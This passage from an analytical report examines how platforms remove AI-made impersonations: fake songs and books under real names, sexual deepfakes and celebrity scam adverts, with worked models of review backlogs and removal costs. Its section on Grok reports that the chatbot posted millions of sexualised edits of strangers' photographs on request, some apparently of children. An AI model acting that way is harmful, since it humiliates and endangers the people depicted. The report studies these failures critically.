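| Instagram | 20 hours | 17% | 81% | 99% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 2% | 15% | 96% |

A 48-hour limit would prevent almost none of the views of a typical post on X, but it could prevent most views of a YouTube video if someone reported the video straight away. A fake song in a singer's catalogue probably accumulates plays more like a YouTube video, because listeners keep returning to an artist's page. Removing it after a week would still prevent most of its plays. Views are a poor measure of the harm from a fake nude, since a single view by a classmate or an employer can do lasting damage.

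Schneider and Rizoiu are more hopeful about X. They count the further posts that each post inspires and conclude that late removal can still be worthwhile for the material that spreads most. Suppose a harmful post leads directly to an average of 0.8 others, each of which does the same. The whole chain then averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts. If removal prevents a tenth of the direct responses, the average falls to 0.72 and the chain to about 3.6 posts, a reduction of 29 percent. For a post that leads to only 0.4 others, preventing the same share shortens the chain by 6 percent.

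They tested the model on tweets from 2022 and estimated that removal after 24 hours would reduce harm by about 29 percent for posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 13 percent for #americafirst. But they assume that the platform also removes every harmful post in the chain after 24 hours. With impersonation, someone may have to find and report each copy first.

### When complaints outrun reviewers

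All of these calculations treat the delay as fixed, but it grows when complaints arrive faster than staff can handle them. Suppose a platform can review 1,000 impersonation complaints a day and receives 1,100. It falls behind by 100 a day. After 90 days it has 9,000 complaints waiting, and if reviewers take the oldest first, a new one waits nine days:

0.10 × 90 = 9.

The wait passes 48 hours on day 20. If the platform published an average wait for the quarter, it would be about four and a half days, half the wait for someone who complains on the last day. Even if complaints then dropped to 900 a day, clearing the queue would take another 90 days.

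A manager could avoid this queue by having reviewers spend 9 percent less time on each complaint, a barely noticeable change. If complaints rose to ten times capacity, reviewers could spend only a tenth of the original time on each. A platform with a legal deadline may therefore meet it by making worse decisions, which its published response times would not reveal.

Schneider and Rizoiu argue that the big platforms have enough staff. They cite a 2020 report that estimated 15,000 moderators for Facebook, 10,000 for YouTube and 1,500 for Twitter, each handling 600 to 800 items a day. At 700 items in an eight-hour day, a moderator spends about 41 seconds on each. That may be enough for obvious spam, but not for finding out whether a singer licensed her voice. The estimates also predate mass layoffs of moderators as major platforms turn to automation, according to *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan,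 Jo and Crockett, 2026), a review of how seven platforms handle reports of intimate images.

Reviewing the most-viewed items first would help. In Edelson and colleagues' English-language data, 1 percent of posts received 58 percent of the engagement, so a small team could deal with most of what people see. But this approach would disadvantage private individuals, because a fake seen by 30 people at one school might stay at the back of the queue for as long as the backlog lasted.

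### The cost of one more fake

Harlan and colleagues write that anyone can make a fake intimate image at little or no cost, often within minutes. Responding to one takes the victim much longer. In Hindi's article, Li, who led the Michigan audit of X, lists the steps as searching for the material, documenting it, reporting it, monitoring the result, and starting again when it reappears on another site.

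The figures in this example are assumptions that readers can change. A fake costs one cent to generate and upload. The victim needs 20 minutes to find it and 10 to report it, and a reviewer needs 6 minutes to decide. If everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, removing a fake costs $12, or 1,200 times as much as making it.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 impersonated users, each with one new fake a week. Each user can spare two and a half hours a week, enough to find and report five fakes. The platform has 20 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on decisions, enough for 6,000 complaints in total.

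| New fakes a week | Cost of making them | Removed if victims search and report by hand | Removed if software finds and reports every fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| 10,000 | $100 | 5,000 (50%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 6,000 (6%) |

At the original volume, victims and reviewers both keep up. At ten times that volume, victims run out of time to file complaints, though reviewers still have time to spare. At a hundred times the original volume, reviewers receive the same number of complaints as at ten times, so the platform could truthfully report no backlog even though 95 percent of new fakes stay up. Hiring more reviewers would not get more fakes removed, because victims have no time to report them.

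If software does the searching and reporting, review capacity becomes the limit. The platform would need about 33 reviewers at a tenfold increase and 333 at a hundredfold. With only 20, it would have to decide each of 100,000 complaints in under 22 seconds. These figures assume the software never raises a false alarm.

The example leaves out a platform's best defence, which is to deal with many fakes at once. If one account uploaded 100 fakes, a reviewer could remove them all by closing the account, and file matching can remove identical copies without further review. These methods are less effective against an uploader who generates a different fake each time and spreads them over many accounts. Raising the cost of uploading would help in that case. If an identity check raised the cost of each upload from one cent to one dollar, the 100,000 fakes would cost $100,000 a week.

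### Figures that platforms do not publish

Platform data could replace most of these assumptions, but the companies keep it private. Techdirt points out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything about the removal requests they receive, and no major platform appears to have released a count. Snap published a transparency report on 30 June 2026, six weeks after the 48-hour duty began, but it covers July to December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also mostly describe the second half of 2025, and Meta now publishes only twice a year.

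The FTC has asked platforms to number each takedown request, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, so platforms should be able to count them easily. The FTC could also publish how many complaints it receives about missed deadlines, although that count would leave out victims who gave up without complaining.

Of the seven services that Harlan and colleagues examined, only X and Reddit clearly count non-consensual intimate images separately. The others use categories such as "Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity", which mix consensual and non-consensual material. X received 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. Reddit received 137,536 in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 percent. Its figures don't show whether the rest were mistaken or whether Reddit rejected tens of thousands of valid reports.

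AI categories have a similar problem. Edited and AI-generated media made up 1.8 percent of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. That category can include a fake earthquake as well as a fake doctor, so the figure doesn't show how many people were impersonated.

Figures on mistaken removals are just as hard to interpret. Harlan and colleagues report that Meta's users appealed 894,000 decisions about adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and that Meta restored 750,000 items. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, equal to nearly 5 percent of the number it removed. Both figures suggest a lot of over-removal, but appealed decisions, like disputed Content ID claims, are not typical, and neither company says how many of the items were alleged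 impersonations.

The closest published measure of how much violating content platforms find is recall, the proportion of violating items that an automated system catches. Platforms must include it in the EU's standard reports. Trujillo and colleagues list a recall of 0.52 for Facebook and 0.94 for TikTok, across all kinds of violation. YouTube reported 0.9996 for adverts and 0.0015 for users' videos. Taken literally, the second figure means that YouTube's systems miss about 998 of every 1,000 violating videos, but Trujillo and colleagues doubt that the two YouTube figures are comparable.

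Several other numbers would help to show whether removal keeps up with AI impersonation:

- **Dates of detection and notice.** With these, researchers could separate the time a fake circulates unnoticed from the time a platform takes to respond.
- **Requests per person.** Techdirt asks platforms to say how many different people their TAKE IT DOWN requests concern. Ten thousand requests about ten people would point to a problem with recurrence, while the same number about ten thousand people would not.
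- **Matches as well as complaints.** YouTube calls the number of likeness removal requests very low but gives no figure, and Sony Music has published its requests without an estimate of the fakes it missed.
- **Repeat uploaders.** A count of new fakes from people whose earlier ones the platform had removed would show whether removal deters anyone.

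## Case reports of songs and books released under real people's names

By March 2025 Sony Music had asked streaming services to remove more than 75,000 AI fakes of its artists' music. A year later the total had passed 135,000, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. That is about 60,000 more in a year, or roughly 164 a day. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen*, reports a total of more than 260,000 by early October 2026, which works out at about 620 a day since March.

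### What Sony's figures count

Some of the increase may come from better searching. Dennis Kooker, who runs Sony Music's global digital business, said in March that the company was investing in firms that identify misuse. A label that searches harder will find more fakes even if uploaders don't post more of them. Press reports also use "songs" and "takedowns" interchangeably, so it's unclear what Sony counts as one fake. If Sony counts a song once for each service that carries it, a single fake on five services adds five to the total.

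Sony thinks the 135,000 were probably only a fraction of what people had uploaded, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal* reports. An outside team could estimate that fraction with a method biologists use to count fish. It would search the services for fakes of Sony's artists over the same few weeks as Sony, then check how many of its finds Sony had also found. If the overlap were 250 out of 1,000, Sony would be finding about a quarter. If that share had held throughout, 260,000 finds would imply about a million fakes:

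260,000 / 0.25 = 1,040,000.

The result would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the most popular songs and miss the same obscure ones.

Sony's figures also count requests, and the services decide what to remove. Sony doesn't appear to have published how many requests succeeded or how long they took. It told the *Financial Times* that it expects platforms to act quickly and stop the same content from reappearing, and that this was an increasingly arduous fight. Repeat uploads therefore seem to be part of the workload, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of it.

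Kooker said the worst fakes appear while an artist is promoting new music, because they exploit the demand the promotion creates. Labels watch their artists' names most closely at such times, but a band that broke up ten years ago may have nobody watching for fakes.

### From the generator to the artist page

A fake song usually starts in a generator such as Suno or Udio, which doesn't need information about whose artist page the song will appear on. The uploader then takes the file to a distributor such as DistroKid, which says it delivers about 40 percent of all new music released worldwide (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). DistroKid's upload form has a section headed "Artist already in Spotify?", which the uploader fills in. The distributor may know whose card paid for the account without knowing whether that person is the artist.

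The streaming service then adds the song to the page the uploader chose, and the 404 Media test suggests the service doesn't reliably check the name either. The distributor is the best place to verify identity, since one check there could protect the artist's page on every service.

Record companies have begun to pressure distributors. According to Boles, the Streaming Integrity Initiative found that DistroKid had distributed 75.8 percent of a set of 1,551 AI-made tracks in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice its claimed share of new music. The set is small, and AI-made tracks do not necessarily impersonate anyone. The initiative also belongs to the record industry's trade body, IFPI, and includes Universal Music Group, which sued DistroKid on 15 September.

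*UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) describes Universal's suit against DistroKid as targeting a pipeline for mass-generated music. But the infringement claim concerns sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal's own recordings, and cloned voices are not central to the case. The company lists 1,000 recordings in its exhibits.

DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the suit on 4 December. It called the claim that its filtering is inadequate "flat-out wrong" and said that Universal had pointed to only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which it kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged. It also argued that it has no reason to welcome scammers, because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing from extra uploads. That's a fair point about DistroKid's motives, but the flat fee also lets customers distribute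 more fakes at no extra cost.

DistroKid had already begun pulling certain tracks from streaming services in October. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of them were made without AI. If the case goes ahead, Universal's lawyers will be able to examine DistroKid's takedown records, which might show how many complaints a distributor receives and how often it acts on them.

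### Spotify's check before release

Spotify opened Artist Profile Protection, its tool for reviewing releases in advance, to all artists on 17 November 2026, after a limited trial (Houghton 2026, *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists*).

An artist who turns the tool on gets a notification when a distributor delivers a release under her name. She can remove herself from most releases before they appear, or up to 28 days afterwards. If she does nothing, the release goes live on her page as scheduled. A stricter setting keeps every release off her page until she approves it. Spotify gives artists who use that setting a code, called an artist key, to share with distributors they trust. Releases delivered with the key need no further approval.

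Spotify seems to have reversed the default during the trial. According to an earlier version of Spotify's help page, a release would not list artists unless they approved it, and DistroKid's instructions describe the same rule. The new default avoids delaying real releases, which matters to a busy musician with many collaborators, but a fake will reach the page of anyone who misses the notification. The stricter setting would suit an inactive band better, but someone has to log in and choose it.

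Declining a release takes the artist's name off it but leaves the song on Spotify, and she has to report the song separately if she wants it taken down. If she doesn't, the uploader may be able to move it to a second profile with the same name, which is where O'Brien found one of the fake Murphy Campbell songs. The tool affects only Spotify, which says no other service offers artists this much control.

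### "Heart on My Sleeve" and the rule on voices

Checking names can't catch a cloned voice released under a different name. In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd. The song spread quickly on TikTok and was played hundreds of thousands of times on Spotify before the main streaming services removed it about two weeks after its release.

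Universal, the world's largest record company, represented both singers and used a copyright notice to get the song off YouTube. The notice relied on a producer tag at the start of the track rather than on the voices. The tag, a short vocal signature, belonged to the producer Metro Boomin, and Universal told The Verge that it was an unauthorised sample. If Ghostwriter had left it out, Universal would have had to argue that the song infringed copyright in some other way, perhaps through the training of the AI model, or rely on the singers' publicity rights. Other users kept uploading copies after the takedown.

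In September 2025 Spotify announced a rule that would have covered the voices directly, allowing vocal impersonation in music only with the artist's authorisation. The rule applies to songs that don't mention the artist if the voice is clearly recognisable, and to songs openly labelled as an "AI version" of someone. Under Spotify's procedure, Drake or his representative would still have to file a claim, but the claim would no longer depend on the producer tag.

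Spotify also promised to speed up its reviews of songs on the wrong artist page and to let artists report these songs before release. It did not publish a target review time, and it has apparently not published any figures since then on how long reviews take.

### What the millions of removed tracks were

In the same announcement, Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. Later reports describe this figure differently. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) called them AI-generated tracks removed in 2025 alone. In October 2026, Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) used the same number for the last year's total. Spotify may have removed about as many tracks in the second year as in the first, but it seems more likely that people are repeating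 an old total.

Spotify's description of spam covers mass uploads, duplicates, songs titled to game search results and artificially short tracks. People did all of these things before generative AI, and none of them requires a real artist's name.

On 20 October 2026, Spotify said that it had excluded over 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations (McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that the company hadn't necessarily deleted these tracks. Keeping a fake out of recommendations reduces its audience, but fans who visit the artist's page can still find it.

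Several different practices turn up in these totals and in news stories about them:

| What someone did | Example | Whose identity they used | Most likely ground for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a new song on a real artist's page | "Water Spring Mountain", credited to Here We Go Magic | The band's name | Wrong artist; false endorsement |
| Released a cloned voice under another name | "Heart on My Sleeve" | The singers' voices | Spotify's voice rule; copyright if the song copies something |
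| Released real recordings under an invented name | *Blue Road*, by "Carey Dupont" | Nobody's | Copyright |
| Released AI music as an invented band | The Velvet Sundown | Nobody's | None, unless it breaks another rule |
| Uploaded songs in bulk to collect royalties | Much of what Spotify calls spam | Often nobody's | Spam or fraud rules |

The album *Blue Road* is almost the reverse of an impersonation. A listener told the Philadelphia folk duo Makeshift Hammer about it, and they recognised their own recordings, retitled and slightly slowed down or sped up (Lyman-Schmidt, 2026, *AI Bots Stole My Music*). Because the recordings are theirs, they have a simple copyright claim.

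Detecting that a song is AI-generated does not show whether it impersonates a real artist. Deezer scans the songs it receives with its own detection software and excludes those it identifies as AI from recommendations. Music Week reported that Deezer received more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, and by early 2026 Deezer was reporting more than 60,000. Sony's 164 requests a day, across all services, would be less than 0.3 percent of the 2026 figure. Sony misses some fakes and represents only some artists, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most AI music doesn't imitate a particular star.

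A label from Deezer might warn listeners that AI made a song on Emily Portman's page, but Deezer could not tell from the label whether Portman had made the song herself or a stranger had put it there. According to Houghton, Apple Music and Amazon Music rely mainly on checks and tags at the distributor stage. Tags depend on honesty, and someone who lies about who the artist is has no reason to tell the truth about how they made the song.

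Spotify's "AI Persona" badge, which began to appear on profiles in September 2026, marks artists who don't appear to be real people. Campbell is a real person, so her page should not get the badge even if someone adds many fake songs to it. Her page might carry Spotify's "Verified" mark, which would make a fake song on it look more trustworthy.

Tidal's policy of paying nothing for fully AI-generated tracks could do more to discourage scammers, if its software recognises the tracks. Many fakes exist to collect royalties, and a scammer who expects none has little reason to upload another. The policy wouldn't stop someone who wanted attention or wanted to embarrass the singer.

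### Luke Temple and the NPR reporter

Here We Go Magic had released nothing since 2015 when "Water Spring Mountain" appeared on the band's pages on Spotify, Tidal, YouTube and other services. Luke Temple, who sang in the band, relied solely on fans' messages to find out about it, Michigan Public reported. Sony, by contrast, can assign people to search for Beyoncé's name every day.

Temple thought his band made a sensible target, "because who's to say we're even checking or paying attention". Scammers had also released fake songs under the names of Uncle Tupelo, which split up in 1994, and the country singer Blaze Foley, who died in 1989. Each fake probably earns very little, so a scammer needs many of them.

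When an NPR reporter asked Spotify about the song, a spokesman said that it would soon come off the band's profile. Tidal confirmed that it had removed the song, and YouTube did not reply. Most musicians can't get a national broadcaster to contact the platforms for them, and it's impossible to tell how long Temple would have waited if he had only filled in the forms.

### Jane Friedman and Amazon's trademark question

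Amazon handled a complaint about fake books in much the same way. In August 2023 a reader told Jane Friedman, an American writer who reports on the publishing industry, about books on Amazon that carried her name. She found about half a dozen that she had not written. They were guides to writing and selling e-books, subjects similar to the ones she covers, and she believed AI had generated them. Some also appeared on her profile at Goodreads, a book-review site owned by Amazon.

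Friedman reported the books, and Amazon asked for the registration number of any trademark in her name. Like most authors, she had none. Amazon closed the case and left the books on sale. She described the exchange on her blog, journalists covered it, and Amazon removed the books within about a day.

Amazon asked for a trademark number, which the law didn't require. US law allows a false endorsement claim without a registered trademark, and a British author could have relied on false attribution without any trademark. A trademark number is easy for a shop to check, and requiring one makes sense when a shoe company complains about counterfeits. But Friedman was an established author with a public record of her real books, so a reviewer could have settled the matter quickly by asking whether she had written these ones.

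The following month, Amazon began requiring self-publishers to tell it when AI has generated a book's text, images or translations, although it doesn't pass this on to shoppers. It also limited each account to three new titles a day, with occasional exceptions, which still allows 1,095 books a year. Neither change involves checking whether the name on the cover belongs to the person uploading the book.

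Temple and Friedman both got results after journalists became involved, which limits the value of such stories as evidence. Reporters choose cases that make good stories, and their questions can speed up the removal they are reporting on. People whose complaints failed and who never found a reporter are missing from the record, so the delays in published cases may be shorter than usual. On the other hand, the press also misses complaints that succeed within a day, because they don't make a story.

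There is no count of fake books comparable to Sony's count of fake songs. Companies such as Link-Busters look for pirated copies of existing books, so their takedown notices wouldn't include an AI-generated novel with a new title.

AI can also attach an author's name to a book that nobody has written. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 titles did not exist, including a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* that it credited to Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to prepare the list for a syndicated supplement and had not checked it. Nobody was trying to impersonate Allende, and there was no book for a shop to remove. But a list like this can lead readers to look for the book, and someone could then generate a novel with that title and sell it to them.

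### Papers under real researchers' names

Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens, found a paper he had not written published under his name in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*. For *False authorship* (2025), he examined the journal's 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations, because AI-generated papers often have few. He concluded that at least 48 were AI-generated. Some carried the names of researchers at prestigious institutions.

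Spinellis picked the most suspicious articles, so the figure of 48 out of 53 can't be generalized to the whole journal, let alone to academic publishing. He also relied partly on his own judgement of the writing and partly on a commercial AI detector, and either can be wrong. The false attribution is easier to establish, because researchers know whether they wrote a paper.

He says the journal used respected names to improve its standing and attract authors who wanted more publications. If he is right, a researcher who complains to the publisher is complaining to the people who used her name. She could complain to the company that hosts the journal's website, but a copyright notice would not apply if the paper copies none of her work. She would also have to contact academic search engines separately, because some build author profiles automatically and may still list the false paper among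 her real ones after the journal removes it.

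## Case reports of sexual deepfakes and scam adverts

People who share sexual deepfakes can move to a website that ignores complaints. Scam advertisers have less choice, because the people they want to reach are on Facebook, Instagram and a few other large platforms. Both groups have reason to return after a removal, but a platform has more ways to stop an advertiser if it knows who is paying for the advert.

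### After a deepfake site closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) found that deepfake activity then increased on all three of the other sites they studied.

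One site was the anonymous forum 4chan. The researchers called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts in each site's sections from November 2024 to September 2025 and compared the deepfake sections with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections, chosen because its post counts had followed the same path as the deepfake section's before the vote. Any gap that opened after the vote was their estimate of the combined effect of the bill and the closure. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other pornographic sections as if it were the deepfake section.

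| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 |

Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the study, so 737 is a large increase. The section also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than its control. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, and 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

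This is good evidence that the bill and the closure did not reduce deepfake activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Website A's rise began in March, before the vote, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. AI image tools also improved during 2025, which would have helped the deepfake sections much more than the ordinary pornography in the controls. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes, so they can't tell how many new contributors came from there.

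The study ended before the Act's 48-hour removal duty began, so it doesn't test that duty, but it suggests where the duty will be weakest. Website A does not appear to honour copyright notices or TAKE IT DOWN requests, and its hosting records point to Belize. Website B seems to comply with requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could process one.

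A victim whose picture is on all three sites might therefore get it removed from Website B, be too late on 4chan and get no answer from Website A. Removal from compliant sites still helps, because a classmate or employer is much more likely to come across a picture on Instagram than on an obscure forum.

### Models that outlast the pictures

Removing a picture also leaves behind the software that made it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted downloadable models that adapt a general image generator to depict a particular person. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Deleting a model from Civitai does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

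The "celebrities" included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer check of about 2,000 models on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. Not all of the models were for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose.

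Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The re-uploaded models amount to about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Other copies were probably circulating privately, but the ban seems to have made many of the models harder to find.

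Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found a similar mixture of disruption and adaptation on 4chan and Reddit. Mentions of tools for making sexual deepfakes rose briefly on 4chan in July and August 2025, which may mean that people were looking for replacements. But an automated count found that only 62 of 17,702 requests on 4chan for others to make an image got a reply with an image or a resource. The software probably missed some replies, but if the real figure is close to that, many people who want these images depend on having an easy tool.

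### Grok on X

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot built into X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request for a sexualised version, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a fake and publishing it had previously been separate steps, usually on separate services.

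#### How many images?

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted the sexualised images Grok posted. Bloomberg reported her figure of about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January, and NBC News reported 7,751 in a single hour on 8 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and judged about 65 percent of the sample to be sexualised. From this it estimated that Grok had posted three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

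Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, well above the 7,751 that Kamachee and colleagues describe as the peak. The two counts must have used different definitions or covered different sets of images. The Center did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of people who had agreed to the picture and photographs that were already sexualised before Grok edited them. Nobody has a reliable figure for the non-consensual images alone, though the number was plainly very large.

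#### What stopped the flow?

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that non-subscribers could still use the same model through Grok's website, its app and other parts of X. Within a week X announced a broader restriction, which also covered subscribers, on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom, the UK regulator, called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

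To measure what was left, Fontana and colleagues then collected a sample of public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve. Software flagged 2,643 of these as possible sexualised images of real people, and a researcher checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for such an image and Grok had produced one.

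That percentage isn't directly comparable with the Center's 65 percent, because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition and counted conversations instead of images. The difference is probably too big for the definitions to fully explain. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a June investigation that still found explicit material on the Grok platform.

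Individual complaints are very unlikely to have caused the drop, because someone would first have had to find and report every image, and most of the people depicted would not have known that a stranger had made one. X could have afforded enough reviewers. At about 41 seconds per item, the pace implied by older estimates of moderators' workloads, reviewing 7,751 images an hour would take about 88 people working continuously. Changing the generator affected every later request, whether or not anybody complained.

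X acted during a public outcry and under pressure from several governments, so complaints in a broader sense did matter. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and NBC News later reported that Apple had threatened to remove it from the App Store. It's hard to say how much each contributed, or how much of the drop came from users losing interest.

Closing accounts would have helped too. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of them. If X had closed each account after its first case, and nobody had come back under another name, 687 cases would not have happened:

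(1,526 − 839) / 1,526 ≈ 45%.

The sample contained only some of each user's requests, so the true reduction might have been larger. The first image from each account would still have appeared.

#### The investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It describes its job as judging whether a site has taken appropriate steps to protect people, so a finding against X would concern X's systems and would not depend on victims reporting each image.

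Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to do its own testing in February and March, using accounts and devices under its control. On 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The case was still open then, nine months after it began. Before making a final decision, Ofcom has to issue its provisional findings to X and consider the company's response.

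The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act in January, and the UK's data protection regulator is also investigating. These cases may eventually lead to large fines or binding changes, but none could have proceeded as fast as the images spread.

British law also has a gap for chatbots that aren't part of a social network. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that an AI image posted on X counts as user content, just like a photograph. The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornographic material. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots.

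### Scam adverts with famous faces

Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, sued Facebook in 2018 over scam adverts that used his name and picture. He dropped the case the next year after Facebook agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project and add a button for reporting scam adverts in the UK. In 2023 a deepfake video of Lewis recommending a fraudulent investment circulated on Facebook. The button made scam adverts easier to report, but someone still had to see each one and recognise it as a scam.

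In October 2024, Meta announced a test of face checks intended to find scam adverts without relying on complaints. The checks compare faces in suspicious adverts with public figures' profile pictures. If a face matches and Meta concludes that the advert is a scam, it blocks the advert. Meta planned to enrol about 50,000 public figures, who could opt out, and said it would delete the facial data after each comparison.

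The system doesn't need to detect whether AI made the picture, because a scam advert with a genuine photograph of Lewis is just as fraudulent as one with a cloned face. The unreliability of deepfake detectors therefore matters less here. But the system only checks faces in adverts that already look suspicious, so it misses scams that don't.

Some people will also be reluctant to let Meta use their facial data. In 2024 the company agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a claim that it had collected biometric data without consent. If Meta has enrolled only public figures, the face check is of little use to a local doctor whose face appears in a supplement advert.

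#### Meta's scam revenue

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. In one document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta called the 10 percent figure rough and too inclusive. It also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025.

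According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices, which was meant to discourage them but also earned Meta more from each advert they bought. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans. But if the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers rated 90 percent likely to be fraudulent are frauds, and the threshold lets them keep advertising.

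The documents also contain a rare estimate of how often Meta handled complaints correctly. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. The users' reports concerned messages rather than adverts, and Meta may have improved since. Still, this record is much worse than the response times in Meta's public reports suggest.

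#### Checking the advertiser

With advertiser verification, a platform checks who is paying for an advert before it checks what the advert contains. Suppose a fraudster prepares 1,000 versions of an investment advert with different celebrities and wording. Reviewing them individually takes 1,000 decisions, each of which may depend on whether the celebrity agreed. Checking the advertiser takes one decision, and none of the adverts runs if the advertiser can't prove its identity. Verification also means that a fraudster whom Meta bans needs a new identity, as well as a new video, to advertise again.

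A verified advertiser can still lie, and fraudsters can hack a real company's account or pay someone to register for them. Identity checks work better when platforms also check that the advertiser may lawfully sell what it is promoting. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed to require such a check for financial adverts on the largest platforms. Under the same deal, a platform could have to compensate a bank that reimbursed a defrauded customer, but only if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent material and the platform had not removed it.

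A second Reuters report, in December 2025, described why Meta had not verified all advertisers. The company estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent. When Taiwan made verification compulsory, scam adverts there fell sharply, but Meta's systems showed some of the blocked adverts to people in other countries instead. This closely resembles the displacement between deepfake forums, except that Meta controlled both the market the adverts left and the markets they moved to.

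In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on platforms' role in impersonation scams, but the request doesn't impose any duties. The agency's existing impersonation rule, in force since 2024, bans scammers from posing as businesses or government bodies. That year the agency also proposed covering the impersonation of individuals, and making companies liable if they provide services that they know, or have reason to know, scammers will use for impersonation. Such liability could give a platform a reason to investigate an advertiser before receiving many complaints.

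### Acting before the upload

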